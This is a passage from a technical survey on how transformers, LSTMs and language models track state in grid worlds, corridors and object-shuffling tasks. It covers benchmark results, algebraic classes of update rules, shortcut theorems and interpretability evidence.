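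Xu and colleagues report baselines of this kind. After 64 events, copying the initial grid gets about half the cells right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.6% of cells right, compared with 51.0% for copying, so it had clearly worked out many of the changes even when its grid contained errors. MiniMax M2.5 got 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for copying. A baseline that skipped the main operations in the first half of the history recovered only 3 of 192 final grids, which suggests the early events matter on this benchmark.

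### When to ask, and how much to reveal in training

In the two-agent task, the questions come after the last line, so training gives the network two correct locations per story. In the random-walk task, a question follows every action. Its 10,000 training walks of 100 actions contain a million correct locations, so the network gets feedback on how each action should have changed the answer. Averaging accuracy over all those questions mixes short walks with long ones, so a designer who asks after every action should report accuracy separately for each number of actions since the reset.

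Fan and colleagues use the locations only as targets and do not feed them back in as input. If they did, each question would require only one update from a known cell, and the network would never have to keep a location for longer than that. (It would still have to keep the heading.)

To test how much seeing the correct intermediate states helps, Liu and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to track five objects being shuffled over 100 steps, and revealed each intermediate state during training only with some probability. As they revealed fewer states, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while the LSTMs stayed accurate. The task and its possible solutions stayed the same, so this setting changed only how hard a solution was to learn.

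Another setting revealed a little information at every step. In a corridor of nine cells, the network saw, and had to predict, only whether the agent was at one of the ends. A transformer scored 100% on this task and at least 99.6% on four others with similarly partial information. This is good evidence that a network can work out a state it never sees, although the corridor score doesn't cover which cell the agent is in.

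### Three classes of update rule

The settings so far affect how much a network has to store, learn or guess. The kind of turn also changes the algebraic class of the update rule, which depends on what happens when the same sequence of actions repeats over and over. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses these classes to sort tracking tasks by difficulty.

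A rule is aperiodic if repeating any sequence of actions eventually has no further effect. Formally, for every sequence x there is a number n such that xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹, where xⁿ means x carried out n times. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons is aperiodic, since pressing "on" a second time does nothing. So is a corridor with a wall at each end, because an agent that keeps stepping right reaches the wall and stays there.

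A lamp with a single button that switches it between on and off is not aperiodic, because another press always changes it, however many came before. It is a counter modulo 2, which records only whether the number of presses is odd or even. A rule is solvable (some papers write "soluble") if a chain of on/off memories and counters of this sort can implement it, where each part may depend on earlier parts but not on later ones. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every rule with finitely many states breaks down into on/off memories and certain indivisible groups of reversible changes. In solvable rules, these groups are all counters.

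The standard non-solvable example is five cups that someone keeps swapping two at a time. The cups have 120 possible orders, and the group of all rearrangements is called S₅. The rearrangements that take an even number of swaps form a group of 60, called A₅, which is the smallest non-solvable group. With four cups or fewer, the group of rearrangements is solvable.

Liu and colleagues note that grids are aperiodic when the agent steps in compass directions and has no heading. This remains true when the agent has a heading and makes absolute turns. If an agent that stops at walls repeats any sequence of actions, every round after the first starts with the same heading, which is either the one set by the sequence's last turn or, if there are no turns, the original one. Each of these rounds therefore applies the same moves in the same directions.

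If two agents make the same sequence of such moves, the one on the left may catch up with the other at a wall, but it can't pass it. One agent's positions at the start of two successive rounds behave like two such agents, so if the first round takes it to the right, the second can't take it to the left. The agent can only keep going right or stop, and on ten columns it must stop within nine rounds. The same holds for rows and for a second agent, so the task is aperiodic.

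The argument for absolute turns fails for relative turns. Repeating "turn left" cycles the heading through four directions, so the heading is a counter modulo 4. Repeating "step forward, turn left" sends the agent around the corners of a small square indefinitely. The heading is the only counter in the task. Carrying out any sequence four times restores the original heading, so the argument for absolute turns applies to the fourfold sequence, and the agent must end up stationary or in a cycle of two or four rounds. A counter modulo 4 can be built from two counters modulo 2, and the location is an aperiodic part that depends on it. The random-walk task is therefore solvable but not aperiodic.

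The two-agent task has about twice as many bits of state as the random-walk task but belongs to an easier class, so the number of states and the class of the rule are separate kinds of difficulty. Both tasks have solvable rules, but a designer could create a non-solvable one by putting five agents on the grid and adding an action that makes two of them swap places.

The two-agent stories never contain a move into a wall, so they do not fully determine the class. A network could have learned a grid whose opposite edges join, so that ten steps east lead back to the start. It would get every legal story right, although its rule would include a counter modulo 10.

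There is a little evidence that headings matter. Fan and colleagues trained agents to find coloured targets in random 9×9 mazes, with and without a heading. Without one, the ordinary transformer performed almost as well as their improved version. They think this may be because the agent no longer had to keep track of its orientation. They also changed the training method between the two setups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

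### StateBench

StateBench is the test set that accompanies the hierarchy paper, and it varies the class of the rule while keeping most other things the same. Each problem has 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, which start with given values and go through between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The model has to give their final values. There are four tiers:

| Tier | What an assignment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
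| Write-once ("r-trivial") | sets a value that never changes | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | replaces the value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Solvable | changes the value by a fixed amount | x = x + 5, modulo some number |
| General finite | swaps the values of two variables | (x, y) = (y, x) |

Every problem starts in the general tier, as a mixture of swaps and ordinary assignments. The generator then makes three easier versions. For the solvable tier, it replaces each swap with an increment. For the aperiodic tier, it replaces each swap with the value the swap would have copied. For the write-once tier, it makes every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same places.

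In the general tier, only problems with 8 or 16 variables can be harder in the algebraic sense, by falling outside the solvable class. Swapping two or four variables stays within that class, as it does with cups.

The first experiment trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The transformers learned the write-once and aperiodic tiers at the training lengths. On longer sequences, transformers with no encoding of word positions got worse immediately, while those with a common encoding called RoPE maintained their performance up to roughly ten times the training length. Neither kind fully learned the general tier, even at the training lengths.

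The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNets, a recent type that stores a matrix of numbers and updates it at each step. They stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on the first three tiers. They also learned the general tier at the training lengths, but the better of two variants stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths. Networks that combined both designs behaved much like the recurrent ones.

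Language models trained on ordinary text did worse than networks trained directly on the task. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and a partly recurrent version of it, did well on the write-once tier, reached about 90% on the aperiodic tier and were at chance on the general tier at every length. These figures are each model's best result across six wordings of the same problem, so they overstate the models' typical performance. The wordings include computer code, spreadsheet cells and people who walk between rooms. Wording also affects difficulty, even though it doesn't change the simulated world. Some small models scored almost perfectly on write-once problems worded as "magic numbers" hidden in filler text, but near chance on the same problems worded as spreadsheet edits.

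The last experiment tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final values, whereas the open models chose among five possible answers. All four did well on the write-once and aperiodic tiers. On the solvable and general tiers, their accuracy fell as inputs got longer, reaching chance at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

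*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median is 0.08 in the two easier tiers, 0.76 in the solvable tier and 0.75 in the general one. Samples of real Python code cluster at both extremes, so the harder kind of tracking seems to matter for ordinary programs.

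The sensitivity figures also show why the results are hard to interpret. In the aperiodic tier, each assignment overwrites the variable's previous value, so even after 64,000 assignments the final values depend on at most 16 lines, one for each variable. A model can get them right by finding the last mention of each name. The solvable tier adds both counters and chains of thousands of steps in which every step matters, and either or both could have caused the drop in the commercial models' scores.

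Grid stories could help show whether a model fails because of the chain of moves or because of the counter. The two-agent task is in the same class as StateBench's aperiodic tier, but "moves-3" adds to the agent's location instead of overwriting it, so the answer depends on a chain of moves. If a model did well on the aperiodic tier but failed on long grid stories with absolute turns, the chain would be the problem. If it handled those stories but failed when the turns became relative, the counter would be the more likely cause. High scores on the aperiodic tier alone don't show that a model could follow an agent around a grid.

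### Mazes with separate controls

*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026) describes grid worlds with separate settings for size, number of steps and mechanics. Each example starts with a maze drawn in text characters, including its walls and the agent's position. The agent steps up, down, left or right and has no heading. The mazes range from 3×3 to 4×5 cells. Some contain keys and treasure, and others contain rivers that carry the agent several cells. The test mazes differ from the training mazes, so a network can't succeed by remembering layouts.

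In the simplest version, the network sees the maze and one action and has to give the new position. A small transformer that Potapov trained from scratch got these results:

| Maze | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3, keys | 2,211 | 100% |
| 4×4, keys | 2,364 | 98.9% |
| 4×5, keys | 2,215 | 82.5% |
| 4×5, keys | 4,489 | 99.8% |
| 3×3, rivers | 1,875 | 98.3% |
| 3×4, rivers | 2,051 | 83.2% |
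| 3×4, rivers | 4,058 | 93.5% |

In mazes with keys, going from nine cells to 20 lowers accuracy by more than 17 points with about the same amount of data, even though the rules for moving are the same. Doubling the data almost makes up for the loss. Rivers add a different difficulty, since with about 4,000 examples the network does worse on a 3×4 river maze than on a larger 4×5 key maze. The comparison is imperfect because Potapov used wider networks for some mazes than for others.

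In a second version, the network is given the starting maze and a list of 1, 2, 4 or 8 actions, without the intermediate positions, and must predict the agent's final position. On the 3×3 key mazes with 4,000 training examples, the transformer reached 99.8% accuracy for two actions and 90.1% for four. If errors accumulated at the same rate per action, 99.8% for two actions would imply about 99.6% for four. The longer task therefore seems harder to learn from the same number of examples, in addition to giving the network more chances to make an error. Potapov reports no accuracy for eight actions in this version.

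These figures also lack simple baselines, which would be fairly high on boards this small. On a 3×3 board with no inner walls, an agent that makes two random moves ends up where it started about 31% of the time, counting attempts blocked by the border as moves.

Potapov also compared networks at the same settings. One had extra memory cells with no particular arrangement. Another kept a two-dimensional memory in the shape of the maze, updated it after each action and had to answer from only the final contents of that memory.

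| Task | Transformer | Extra memory | Maze-shaped memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 keys, 4 actions | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 4×4 keys, 2 actions | 95.1% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 3×4 rivers, 2 actions | 88.1% | 86.8% | 97.3% |

All three networks trained on the same larger mixtures of mazes and action counts. Extra memory alone made performance slightly or clearly worse, while memory shaped like the maze nearly removed the effect of size and horizon. So a setting's difficulty depends partly on whether the network's memory suits the world, as the entity network's slots suit a world of separate agents.

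In the third version, the network has to produce a sentence after each action saying what happened, such as bumping into a wall or picking up a key, and it sees the correct earlier sentences as it goes. Over eight actions in the 3×3 key mazes, the ordinary transformer got 98.1% of the sentences right but only 86.9% of the complete sequences. The network with the maze-shaped memory got 99.96% and 99.7%. Its few errors were about whether the agent had a key when it reached a chest, which the questions about position don't cover.

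## Correct answers without step-by-step tracking

In Fan and colleagues' random-walk task, a single agent moves around an 8×8 grid by randomly choosing one of three actions each time: step forward one cell, turn left or turn right. After every 100 actions, the agent returns to the start, and a special symbol in the input marks the return.

The agent's final position depends on the order of its actions. Suppose the agent faces north, well away from the walls. "Forward, left, forward" takes it one cell north and one cell west, while "left, forward, forward" takes it two cells west. Both sequences contain two forward steps and one left turn, so a network that only counted actions couldn't tell them apart.

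Fan and colleagues argue that a transformer can't solve the task by updating a stored location, because it soon runs out of layers. They also considered a network that works out the location from the whole list of actions at once. They thought this was feasible because attention reaches every action. But they thought it would be hard, because the effect of each step depends on the heading and the walls, neither of which the network has worked out yet.

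### Adding recurrence to a transformer

Fan and colleagues call their improved transformer, which reads the finished results of earlier positions, the Feedback Transformer. Write x_t^l for the vector that layer l produces at action t. The network blends the vectors from all layers into a single memory vector m_t, using learned weights w, and every layer at later actions attends to these memory vectors:

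```
m_t   = Σ_l softmax(w)_l · x_t^l
z_t^l = Attn(x_t^l, {m_1, ..., m_{t-1}})
```

The depth of the computation therefore grows with the length of the walk, and the network can make a new update at every action.

Both networks had four layers and could attend to the previous 100 actions, which always covered the whole walk. The ordinary transformer was right 68% of the time and the Feedback Transformer 100%.

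The 68% is too high for Fan and colleagues' explanation. A four-layer network that used one layer per action would lose track of the agent after four of the 100 actions. Guessing would help a little, since every walk starts in the same cell and about two thirds of the actions are turns, but it could hardly raise the average to 68%. The transformer must have combined many actions in each layer, though not reliably.

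In *Staircase Attention for Recurrent Processing of Sequences*, Ju, Roller and colleagues (2021) made the walks four times as long and tried forms of recurrence that are faster to train. The Feedback Transformer is slow to train because it processes one position at a time. On a collection of Reddit discussions, it took 3,260 milliseconds per training batch, against 178 for an ordinary transformer. The Staircase network takes in a block of new actions at a time and processes them together with the vectors it has already computed for earlier ones. A variant called the Ladder runs the whole sequence through the same four layers several times, which makes it deeper but doesn't give it recurrence through time.

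On walks of 400 actions, the best run of the ordinary transformer had an error of 84.1%, while the best runs of the Feedback, Staircase and Ladder networks each had an error of 0.1%. The ordinary transformer was a version called Transformer-XL, which stores earlier activations so that it can handle long inputs. The averages over ten runs are more informative than these best runs. The layer counts below follow from the published settings and give the length of the longest chain of layers between the first action and the last answer.

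| Network | Layers in the chain | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 4 | 90.1% |
| Ladder, 2 passes | 8 | 75.1% |
| Ladder, 4 passes | 16 | 35.5% |
| Ladder, 8 passes | 32 | 3.2% |
| Staircase, 32 new actions at a time | 56 | 1.0% |
| Feedback Transformer | 1,600 | 0.1% |

Ju and colleagues repeat the argument from depth, but their Ladder result is strong evidence against using it to explain the failures. If the 32-layer Ladder network handled one action per layer, it could follow the agent through only the first 32 of 400 actions. It was right about 97% of the time on average, so it must have handled many actions per layer. Even the Staircase network, which does have recurrence through time, had far fewer layers in its chain than the walk had actions.

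The ordinary transformer's scores on the two walk lengths may be closer than they look. If it had been right on 68% of the first 100 actions and wrong on all the rest, its error over 400 actions would have been 83%. Neither paper reports accuracy by position, so this is only one possible explanation.

### Combining actions before knowing the state

The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues describe work by combining actions. A shortcut in their sense gives the correct state for every possible sequence of a given length, whereas elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means a misleading pattern that happens to work on the training data. They also exclude solutions that need an enormous network, such as a lookup table of all sequences. For sequences of 100 actions, with three possible actions at each step, that table would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries.

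Their first theorem is that a transformer can simulate any world with finitely many states using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The transformer can do this by combining actions instead of updating a state. For example, "forward, left" moves a north-facing agent one cell north and turns it west, and moves an east-facing agent one cell east and turns it north. If a wall is in the way, the agent only turns. A table with one entry for each of the 256 possible starting states records the results, and the network can fill it in without using the agent's actual state.

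The network can then join the table for "forward, left" to the table for the next two actions, which gives a table for four. Each round doubles the number of actions covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 actions and nine for 400. Finally, the network looks up the starting state in the combined table. Working out the result for every possible heading gets around the difficulty that Fan and colleagues raised, that the heading isn't known yet.

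The drawback of this construction is its width. The vectors grow in proportion to the number of states, and the small network inside each layer grows with the square of that number. For the random walk, the square is 65,536.

A second theorem shows that for solvable rules, which are built from on/off memories and counters, the number of layers can stay the same however long the sequence is. The general bound on that number grows with |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For 256 states, it comes to about half a million layers before any constant factor, far more than using one layer per action. A practical constant-depth solution therefore has to take advantage of the particular world.

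Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can give correct answers for non-solvable rules at every input length, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. They expect the classes to be different. This limit doesn't apply to the random-walk task, which is solvable.

### Two layers for a corridor

Their third theorem covers a corridor with a wall at each end, where the agent steps left or right and stays put if a wall is in the way. Two attention layers are enough to compute the agent's position, whatever the length of the corridor or the sequence.

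Take four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and an agent that starts in cell 0 and makes the moves R R R R L:

| Move | Running sum | Actual cell |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 3 |
| L | 3 | 2 |

The running sum counts R as +1 and L as −1 and ignores the walls, so it goes wrong at the fourth move. The algorithm corrects it in three steps:

1. Compute the running sum after every move. Each sum is a simple total, so a single attention layer can compute all of them in parallel.
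2. Find the latest contact with a wall. Going back from the end, take the shortest stretch in which the sum has four different values, one for each cell of the corridor. Here it runs from the first move to the last, with sums 1, 2, 3, 4, 3. The lowest sum comes after the first move and the highest after the fourth. The highest comes later, so the agent was at the right-hand wall, in cell 3, after the fourth move.
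3. Add the change in the sum since then. It has gone from 4 to 3, so the agent is in cell 3 − 1 = 2.

Step 2 works because the sum rises by three between its lowest and highest points. If the right-hand wall stopped no moves during that rise, the agent moved at least three cells to the right, which puts it in cell 3 of a four-cell corridor. Moves stopped by the left-hand wall only leave the agent further right than the sum alone would put it. If the right-hand wall did stop a move, the agent was in cell 3 at that moment. The sum's highest value is at least as high as its value then, so the agent must be in cell 3 again when the sum peaks. After the later extreme, the sum stays strictly between the two extremes, so the agent doesn't touch a wall again and the difference in step 3 is exact. The same reasoning applies with left and right swapped when the lowest sum comes later.

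Near the start of a sequence, the sum may not yet have taken four different values. The algorithm therefore adds imaginary left moves before the first real move. These don't change the agent's position, because it starts against the left-hand wall.

For a corridor of four cells, the transformer's second attention layer has seven heads (parallel lookups). Each looks for the latest move at which the sum differed from its present value by a particular amount, from −3 to +3. The small network after the attention layer compares the positions they find, identifies the wall and computes the cell. It must find the smallest of several numbers, which takes either an extra operation called max-pooling or a deeper or wider network than usual. "Two layers" therefore counts only the attention layers.

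The algorithm computes the final answer without computing the cell after the second or third move. When the network outputs a cell after every move, it runs the same calculation separately at each position, and no answer depends on the previous one.

### From the corridor to the random walk

Liu and colleagues extend the corridor to a two-dimensional grid by running one corridor for the columns and another for the rows. Their grids have no headings. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, combines their results to add relative turns.

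Nothing blocks a turn, so the heading doesn't depend on where the agent is. Each left turn can count as +1, each right turn as −1 and each step forward as 0. If the agent starts facing north, the running sum modulo 4 gives the heading, where 0 is north, 1 is west, 2 is south and 3 is east. One attention layer can compute this sum for all positions in parallel, and the small network after it can take the remainder.

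Once the heading is known at every position, the network can replace each step forward with a step in a compass direction. Suppose the agent starts in the south-west corner, at column 0 and row 0, facing north:

| Action | Sum of turns | Heading | Column step | Row step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | west | 0 | 0 |
| forward | 1 | west | −1 | 0 |
| right | 0 | north | 0 | 0 |
| forward | 0 | north | 0 | +1 |
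| right | −1 | east | 0 | 0 |
| forward | −1 | east | +1 | 0 |
| forward | −1 | east | +1 | 0 |

On an empty rectangular grid, only the column determines whether a wall blocks a step east or west, and only the row determines whether a wall blocks a step north or south. Each column of steps in the table is therefore a corridor problem, where 0 means "do nothing", which the theorem allows. The column steps add up to +1, but the wall blocked the first one, so the corridor algorithm gives column 2. Applied to the row steps, it gives row 1.

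The network can process the two corridors in parallel, so the whole solution takes three attention layers, one for the heading and two for the corridors. Starting from another cell only requires adding a fixed list of imaginary moves from the corner to that cell. The symbol that sends the agent back to the start adds a reset to the rule, but the rule remains solvable, so the depth stays constant.

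The transformer that Fan and colleagues trained had four layers, one more than this solution needs for a single walk. With four heads in each layer, it may still have been too narrow for this construction, which uses 15 heads for each corridor of eight cells. But trained networks can work with fewer heads than the proof uses. For a corridor of nine cells, the proof needs 17 heads, while Liu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with eight heads that reached 100% accuracy. Fixed depth does not make the random-walk task impossible for a transformer, so the 2020 result is better explained as a failure to learn a solution.

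### What training found

Even when good weights are proven to exist, training may not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 worlds, including corridors, counters, nested brackets and rearrangements of several objects, with 20 runs for each combination of world and number of layers. Each sequence had 100 actions, and the networks had to give the state after every action.

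In every world, the best run at some depth got more than 99% of the states right. That includes the two non-solvable worlds, for which no constant depth is likely to work at every length. The best and median runs were often far apart:

| World | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 9 cells | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Ring of 4 cells, agent can step or turn around | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
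| Counter modulo 4 | 4 | 99.9% | 64.2% |
| Rearrangements of 5 objects | 8 | 51.8% | 37.6% |
| Rearrangements of 5 objects | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The ring is the closest of these to the random walk, because the effect of a step depends on which way the agent faces. Three layers were enough for it, and most runs succeeded. None of the 19 worlds has both a heading and walls.

A counter modulo 4 follows the same rule as the heading in the random walk, with nothing else to track. Liu and colleagues trained networks on this counter with between 600,000 and five million fresh sequences, but at four layers, the depth that Fan and colleagues used, the median run got only 64.2% of the states right. Fan and colleagues' 2020 transformer had to learn both the counter and the effects of the walls from 10,000 walks.

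A shortage of data is a plausible cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a six-layer transformer needed about 20,800 training sequences to learn a counter modulo 5, with 30 inputs and an answer required after each, while an LSTM needed 31. The transformer would probably need fewer for a counter modulo 4, but the random walks were also more than three times as long as those sequences. The same 10,000 walks were enough for the Feedback Transformer, so the amount of data needed depends heavily on the network's design.

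Worlds with more complicated rules generally needed deeper networks, but the algebraic class did not predict the depth exactly. In the best runs, networks needed ten layers to pass 99% accuracy on the even rearrangements of four objects, which are solvable, but only seven on those of five objects, which are not. Liu and colleagues note that the larger world has more possible states, so each correct answer in training carries more information.

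They also looked at the attention patterns of four-layer networks trained on the corridor. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier moves, as a running sum requires. In the last layer, some heads concentrated on moments when the agent was at the left-hand wall, and others on moments when it was at the right-hand wall. After such a moment, these heads did not attend to anything before it. The corridor algorithm likewise discards everything before the latest wall contact.

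The attention patterns are good evidence that at least part of the algorithm occurs in trained networks, but they show only which positions feed into a vector, not whether the answer depends on those positions. Intervening on the activations would test this better. Liu and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and do not claim that the networks learned the same solution as the one in their proof.

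### Unusual counts and longer sequences

Networks often learn shortcuts that work only on sequences similar to their training data. Liu and colleagues tested this with parity, the task of saying whether a sequence of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on 40-digit sequences in which zeros and ones were equally likely, then tested them on sequences of the same length with different proportions of ones. The transformer became less accurate as the proportion moved further from one half, while the LSTM made no errors at any proportion.

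The transformer probably counts the ones and has learned separately which counts are odd. In 40 fair coin flips, the number of heads is below 10 or above 30 less than once in a thousand times, so training provides very few examples of such totals. Accuracy did fall as the count moved away from 20, and it fell more for low counts than for high ones. In training, a low count usually comes near the start of a sequence, so the network may have learned to associate low counts with early positions. When the researchers shifted the position numbers at random during training, accuracy on low counts improved a lot.

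A network that flips a stored bit each time it reads a 1 does not have this weakness, because it only handles two states. The shortcut needs a running total, which is not part of the simulated world and has many more possible values than the state.

The same test would work well on the random walk. In 100 random actions, the sum of turns typically ends within about eight of zero, but if nine turns in ten were to the left, it would end near 53. The rule, the grid and the number of actions would stay the same. A network that updated the heading after each turn would still need only four headings, while one that added up the turns would reach totals that did not occur in training. A drop in accuracy would therefore suggest that the network keeps a running sum, and length could not be the cause.

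Liu and colleagues also tested parity and nested brackets on sequences of up to 128 symbols after training at length 40. The LSTM stayed perfect, but the transformers' accuracy fell sharply beyond the training length, partly because they had never seen position numbers above 40. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training to cover the higher ones reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On the corridor of nine cells, two ways of encoding sequence positions did about equally well at the training length, but the more common one, built from sine waves, did much worse than the other at twice that length.

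The transformer passed the longer tests only when it had to output each state and use it to compute the next one, and its attention was also biased towards recent positions. Without that bias, outputting the states didn't help, because the network could ignore them and use its shortcut.

### What longer sequences can separate

Length generalisation, meaning accuracy on sequences longer than any in training, is the usual test of whether a network has learned a reusable rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues found some support for using it this way. They added up the training data that separate networks needed to learn a counter at each length from 2 to 10, then divided the total by the amount one network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that training on one length helps with the others. For transformers, the ratio was about 1 or lower, and in one format it was 0.28,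 so learning all the lengths together took more data than learning them separately. LSTMs had ratios far above 1 in the formats that suited them. The networks with high ratios were also the ones that stayed accurate on longer sequences.

A high score on longer sequences is therefore good evidence that the network hasn't learned a separate solution for each length, but it doesn't show that the network updates its state one action at a time. The corridor algorithm uses two attention layers at any length and is always correct if the arithmetic is exact. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes a version whose size does not grow with the sequence, using units whose output is a periodic function of their input.

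*Rational Transductors* (2026) describes another parallel method, which adds a component called a weighted automaton to a transformer. One parallel calculation can produce the automaton's entire history of states, and the depth of that calculation grows only logarithmically with sequence length. If the automaton has learned to track the state correctly on short sequences, it must also do so on sequences of any length. The network computes every intermediate state but doesn't have to do so in order. A test that measures only accuracy could not distinguish it from an LSTM.

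A network can also score low while updating step by step. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), an LSTM trained to follow rearrangements of five objects got 99.9% of sequences right at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000. Since an LSTM updates its vector at every input, the decline must come from errors in what the vector stores or how the network updates it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that LSTMs failed on longer sequences when they had to read all the inputs before writing out every intermediate result. The LSTMs' memory was too small for that, though they could follow the state well in other formats.

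Details of the input can matter more than recurrence does. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained two types of transformer on 2 to 10 swaps among five objects. One applied the same layer once per swap. The other had seven different layers and used about the same amount of computation in training. When tested on 11 to 19 swaps, the repeated layer got all five objects right in 90.6% of cases and the seven layers in 28.1%. Adding standard position numbers to the repeated layer's input lowered its score to 18.0%, and also writing each swap as a short sentence instead of a single symbol lowered it to 0.3%. All three versions of the repeated-layer model were perfect at the training lengths and applied the layer once per swap.

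A larger repeated block handled longer sequences, getting 35.1% correct on 20 to 40 swaps, but was still close to chance on 40 to 80. Applying a layer once per action doesn't guarantee that each application carries out one action. *PAR* (2026) trains a network so that its repeated steps match the steps of the task. After training on up to 16 swaps described in ordinary language, its best version reached 79% accuracy on 64 swaps, where chance is 17%.

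Recurrent networks may also need a lot of training before they find a reusable rule. According to *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), recurrent networks learning parity at first represent different histories with different internal states. These states later merge, and the networks suddenly go from partial to full generalisation. Testing a recurrent network before this change could make it look incapable of a task it would learn with more training.

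The entity network of 2016 doesn't store the lines it reads, so it has to update its slots as it goes. A transformer can look back at the whole story, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) observes that it can often retrieve information from its input instead of tracking changes. A transformer that matched the entity network's 92% accuracy after 80 lines might have updated a location line by line with occasional errors, or it might have added up all the moves when the question came and got a few large totals wrong.

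## State kept while reading, worked out when asked, or written down

Updating a location at every line and adding up the moves at the end leave different activations before the question. Consider this story:

```
agent1 is at (3,5)
agent1 faces-N
agent2 is at (8,2)
agent2 faces-W
agent1 moves-2
agent2 moves-4
agent1 faces-E
agent1 moves-1
where is agent1?
```

Agent 1 ends at (4,7) and agent 2 at (4,2). A network can find agent 1's location in three ways:

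- *Keeping the state while reading.* The network updates its record at every line. It can't know which agent the question will name, so it has to keep both cells, and both headings in case another move follows.
- *Working out the state when asked.* While reading, the network stores only what each line says. When the question names agent 1, it gathers the five lines about that agent and combines them. It never has to compute agent 2's cell.
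- *Writing the state down.* Before answering, the network outputs text such as "agent1 is now at (3,7)", which becomes part of its input for the next step. Language models do this when they reason in words.

Each way predicts something different about the activations:

| | Decodable before the question | Decodable after the question | What an intervention must alter to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
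| Kept while reading | both agents' current cells | both agents' cells | the latest stored state |
| Worked out when asked | the content of single lines | agent 1's cell only | the stored content of lines about agent 1 |
| Written down | the content of single lines | the next state the network will write | the written states |

In a language model, the activations at a line depend only on that line and earlier ones. If a readout classifier finds agent 2's cell in those activations, the model computed it before the question appeared.

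But finding the right cell at every line does not prove that the network computed each cell from the one before. A transformer can instead compute the state after each action separately, as in the corridor algorithm. Researchers therefore also have to trace where each state came from.

### Shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how language models compute the order of three or five objects as the objects are rearranged. They trained the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct order as the target after each one, so the models had to compute the state at every position.

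They used readout classifiers at each layer and an intervention they call prefix patching. They take two sequences, A and B, that differ only in their first action and so end in different orders. They run the model on B, but at one layer they overwrite the activations at the first t positions with those from A. If the output switches to A's final order, the information about the first action was still within those t positions at that layer. If the output doesn't change, the information had already moved to later positions.

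They compared the results with four candidate algorithms:

| Algorithm | What the layers do | How information about the first action spreads | States decodable after six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | each adds one action to the state | one position per layer | about 6 of 100 |
| Parallel | a fixed number compute everything | to the end at once | all, if six layers are enough |
| Associative | each joins neighbouring groups of actions | twice as far with each layer | about 64 of 100 |
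| Parity-associative | early layers find the parity, later ones join groups | partly at once, partly by doubling | about 64 of 100, with parity known earlier |

The associative algorithm is the doubling method from the shortcut theorems. The parity of a rearrangement is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. A network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects). It then needs the associative algorithm only to choose among the rest.

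Each trained model matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. The classifiers and the patching agreed on which pattern each model matched, and neither gave evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the fully parallel algorithm. The attention patterns were also consistent with this division, since only the parity-associative models had early attention heads that concentrated on odd rearrangements.

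This result is partly due to depth, because the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers, too few to use the sequential method on 100 actions. Short sequences are more informative because the model had enough layers to use the sequential method on them. When the researchers broke the classifier results down by length, they still found that the length of the sequences solved grew exponentially with layer depth.

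Chance partly determined which of the two methods a model learned, and sometimes the order of the training data alone made the difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity method otherwise. Model size had little effect. The researchers could also steer models towards the parity method by first training them to predict parity.

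Both types were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the associative type generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Models of the parity type still got the parity of the answer right on sequences too long for them to get the full order right. A similar test might work on the random walk, with the heading in place of parity. If a network computes the heading first and the cell separately, its headings should stay correct on longer walks than its cells do.

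None of the three ways fully describes these models. The current state can be decoded before any question is asked, as it could be in a network that keeps the state, but the model builds it from groups of actions instead of updating the previous state. Li, Guo and Andreas warn that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given algorithm, and they leave open whether models use the same methods on ordinary language.

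### Boxes and the removal tag

Tang and colleagues studied language models that had no special training for the task, mainly CodeLlama-13B, with Llama-3.1-70B for longer stories. They could read out the contents of the box being asked about but not the locations of all the objects, which fits the second way, working out the state when asked. Other classifiers could tell with high accuracy which objects the story had mentioned, so that information was present in the models. But even at the instruction that changed a box, the researchers could not decode that box's updated contents.

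After the question appears, the model seems to combine all the relevant instructions in parallel, at the last word before the answer. If it had applied them one after another, using one layer for each, the box's earlier contents should have been decodable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not.

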